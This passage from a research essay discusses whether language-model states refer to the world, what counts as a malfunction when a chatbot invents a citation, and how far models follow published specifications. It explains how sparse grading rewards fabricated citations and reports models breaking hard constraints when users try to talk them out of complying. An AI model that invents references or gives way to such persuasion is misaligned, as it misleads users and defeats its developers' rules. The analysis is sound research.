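Training history may also affect whether anything inside a model refers to the world or only to text. Philosophers have long asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question in *The Vector Grounding Problem* about networks, which work with lists of numbers called vectors. They distinguish several kinds of grounding and consider referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it stands for, to be the important one.

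Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models, especially those trained on human feedback, have states that refer to the world. They draw on theories that resemble Millikan's account of the frog, in which a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and selection favoured it for doing so. Suppose a network has a state that links Australia with Canberra. Pretraining favoured this state because it helped to predict sentences. If every document had wrongly named Sydney as the capital, a state linking Australia with Sydney would have lowered the loss just as well. But if human raters then mark down false answers, the fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain why the state survived. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such reference.

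One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour that answer, so perhaps the model's internal state is about raters' opinions rather than about the capital. The same ambiguity arises over whether a frog's tongue is for catching flies or for catching food. Automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, do not depend on a rater's opinion, but they cover fewer subjects.

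*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for grounding without human feedback in limited domains. It asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. Grounding does at least provide a standard of correctness. If selection favoured an internal state because it tracked capitals, that state is in error when it links Australia with Sydney, regardless of what anyone wanted from the model.

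### A citation to an article that does not exist

A user asks a chatbot for research on an obscure subject. It replies with an author, a title, a journal and a year, all in perfect format, but there is no such article. Whether this is a malfunction depends on what the chatbot is for:

| What the model is for | Verdict on the false citation | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| What pretraining selected for | Proper working | More inventions on subjects that the training text rarely covers, still in perfect format |
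| What all of its training selected for | A malfunction only if training favoured real citations over invented ones | Fewer inventions on subjects where graders checked |
| What the developer intends | A malfunction or a defective design | An attempt to correct it in a later version |
| What users do with it | A failure for a lawyer, a success for a novelist | Lawyers checking its citations or switching to a system that searches a library |

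Pretraining scored the probabilities that the network gave to words in existing text, not text that the network wrote, so it did not directly penalise invented articles. Suppose the network gives the right author a probability of 0.8, and gives the right title, journal and year the same probability when the preceding items are correct. A chatbot that draws each item at random from these probabilities will get the whole citation right about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If it always took the most probable item, the same weights would produce the right citation every time. The error therefore comes partly from how the chatbot chooses words, which is part of the larger system that Shanahan distinguishes from the bare-bones model.

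Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, also deny that such errors are incidental defects and attribute them to the structure of the transformer. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) rejects the word "hallucination" as misleading, because models are language generators with "no algorithm for truth". On this view, a model produces true and false citations in the same way, and a reader can't tell them apart from the output alone. But the primer mentions an intuition that several models would be unlikely to make up the same thing. If that is right, agreement between models is some evidence that an article exists, even if none of them checked.

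If we consider the whole training history, what a language model is for depends on how carefully graders worked. Suppose a citation earns 1 point if it is real, or if it is false and nobody checks it. It earns 0 if a grader finds that it is false, and admitting ignorance earns 0.4. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right does better by citing something unless graders check more than three quarters of its citations. If they check fewer, training has favoured citations that look real, and a model that invents one is doing what it is for. One could test this with two subjects that are equally rare in the training text, where graders checked citations on only one. Pretraining alone gives no reason to expect more invented citations on one subject than on the other.

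The false citation is a failure by the developer's standards, since developers want their chatbots to be honest. It fits Baker's definition of a malfunction if the user was competent and was using the chatbot as intended. But every copy of the model has the same weights and is liable to the same mistake, so the fault is more like the Pinto's petrol tank than a broken spring in one clock. Knowing what the developer intended helps to predict how they will respond to the fault, but is little help in predicting when it will recur.

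If we judge a language model's output by its use, the same invented reference can be a success for a novelist who needs one for an imaginary scholar and a failure for a lawyer preparing a court filing. We can call the lawyer's reliance on the chatbot a misuse only if someone other than the lawyer gave the chatbot a purpose. For example, in its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft tells customers who build applications on OpenAI's models to limit "misuse beyond the application's intended purpose". The standard here comes from whoever decided what the application was for.

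### Published specifications

Developers now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several Claude models, sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, contains hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and defaults that users and application developers can change. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages, concentrates on keeping humans in control and is meant to guide model development from 2027.

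These documents contain represented rationales, since somebody had the reasons in mind and wrote them down. But a written reason explains a feature only if it helped produce that feature, so Microsoft's draft cannot explain anything the company's models did before anyone used the draft to develop them.

A feature can also have both kinds of rationale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering problems that require difficult calculations. Models now acquire this habit through reinforcement learning. The habit had a represented rationale but would now appear without one, presumably because working through a problem leads to more right answers.

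OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour, that helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". OpenAI says models may depart from the document because training lags behind a revision, accidentally teaches something that conflicts with it, or cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as the agents that ran past the coin did. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the behaviour a model's creators intend from how the model actually behaves.

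### How often models depart from them

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts. A model from each company then judged whether its own answers followed that company's rules. Anthropic's model judged 82 per cent of its answers compliant, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's figure is hard to interpret because the rules used for it came from a 2022 paper on an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

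Some of the apparent failures came from the wording of the rules. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Someone predicting from the rule's purpose rather than its exact words would have expected the instructions. In other cases, the Model Spec supports no prediction. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), a study of twelve models, the judge labels an answer "ambiguous" if the Model Spec does not make clear whether it is acceptable.

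*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own 596-prompt test of how well models follow the Model Spec. In one prompt, the developer of an application tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A model that follows the Model Spec writes one. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation arises.

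Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, applied more pressure by testing every rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to talk the model out of complying. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's hard constraints in 36.2 per cent of these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke those in Anthropic's constitution, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them in 3.4 per cent. The figures depend on the judge. On a sample of GPT-4o's answers, the main judge found violations in 35 per cent and two others found them in 22.5 and 42.5 per cent, though all three ranked the models in almost the same order. The rates are probably too high, because the researchers left out rules against the most dangerous content, which models obey most reliably, and lost the exceptions to some rules when extracting them.

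GPT-4o is also more than a year older than the version of the Model Spec in the test, so parts of that document could not have influenced its training. GPT-5.5, which came out after that version, broke the hard constraints 31.7 per cent of the time on a subset of the tests, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which Anthropic had not trained to follow OpenAI's document, broke them 22.0 and 23.2 per cent of the time.

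If developers' intentions reliably shaped their models, each model should do especially well on its own developer's document. Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign of this. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, but so did Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the constitution is easier to follow. After they adjusted for this, the advantage on a model's own document ranged from −2.7 to +3.8 points, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

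The two documents have many of the same requirements, so this does not show that intentions are useless for prediction. A model trained to be honest for Anthropic will also satisfy OpenAI's rules about honesty. Rules that only one developer has are a better test, and Ahmed and colleagues report such a case. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long, with no preaching. Anthropic's models followed the Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but OpenAI's models did well on this rule, while Anthropic's did badly because their refusals were long and sometimes sounded judgemental.

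Predictions based on the developer's intention also become less reliable when users push against that intention. Rhodes and Singer scored compliance from 0 to 1, giving more weight to hard constraints. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.21 between the direct requests and the attempts to talk it out of complying, while the scores of the two Claude models hardly changed. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave but not how well it will resist pressure from users, so nobody could have predicted from them alone which model would become less compliant.
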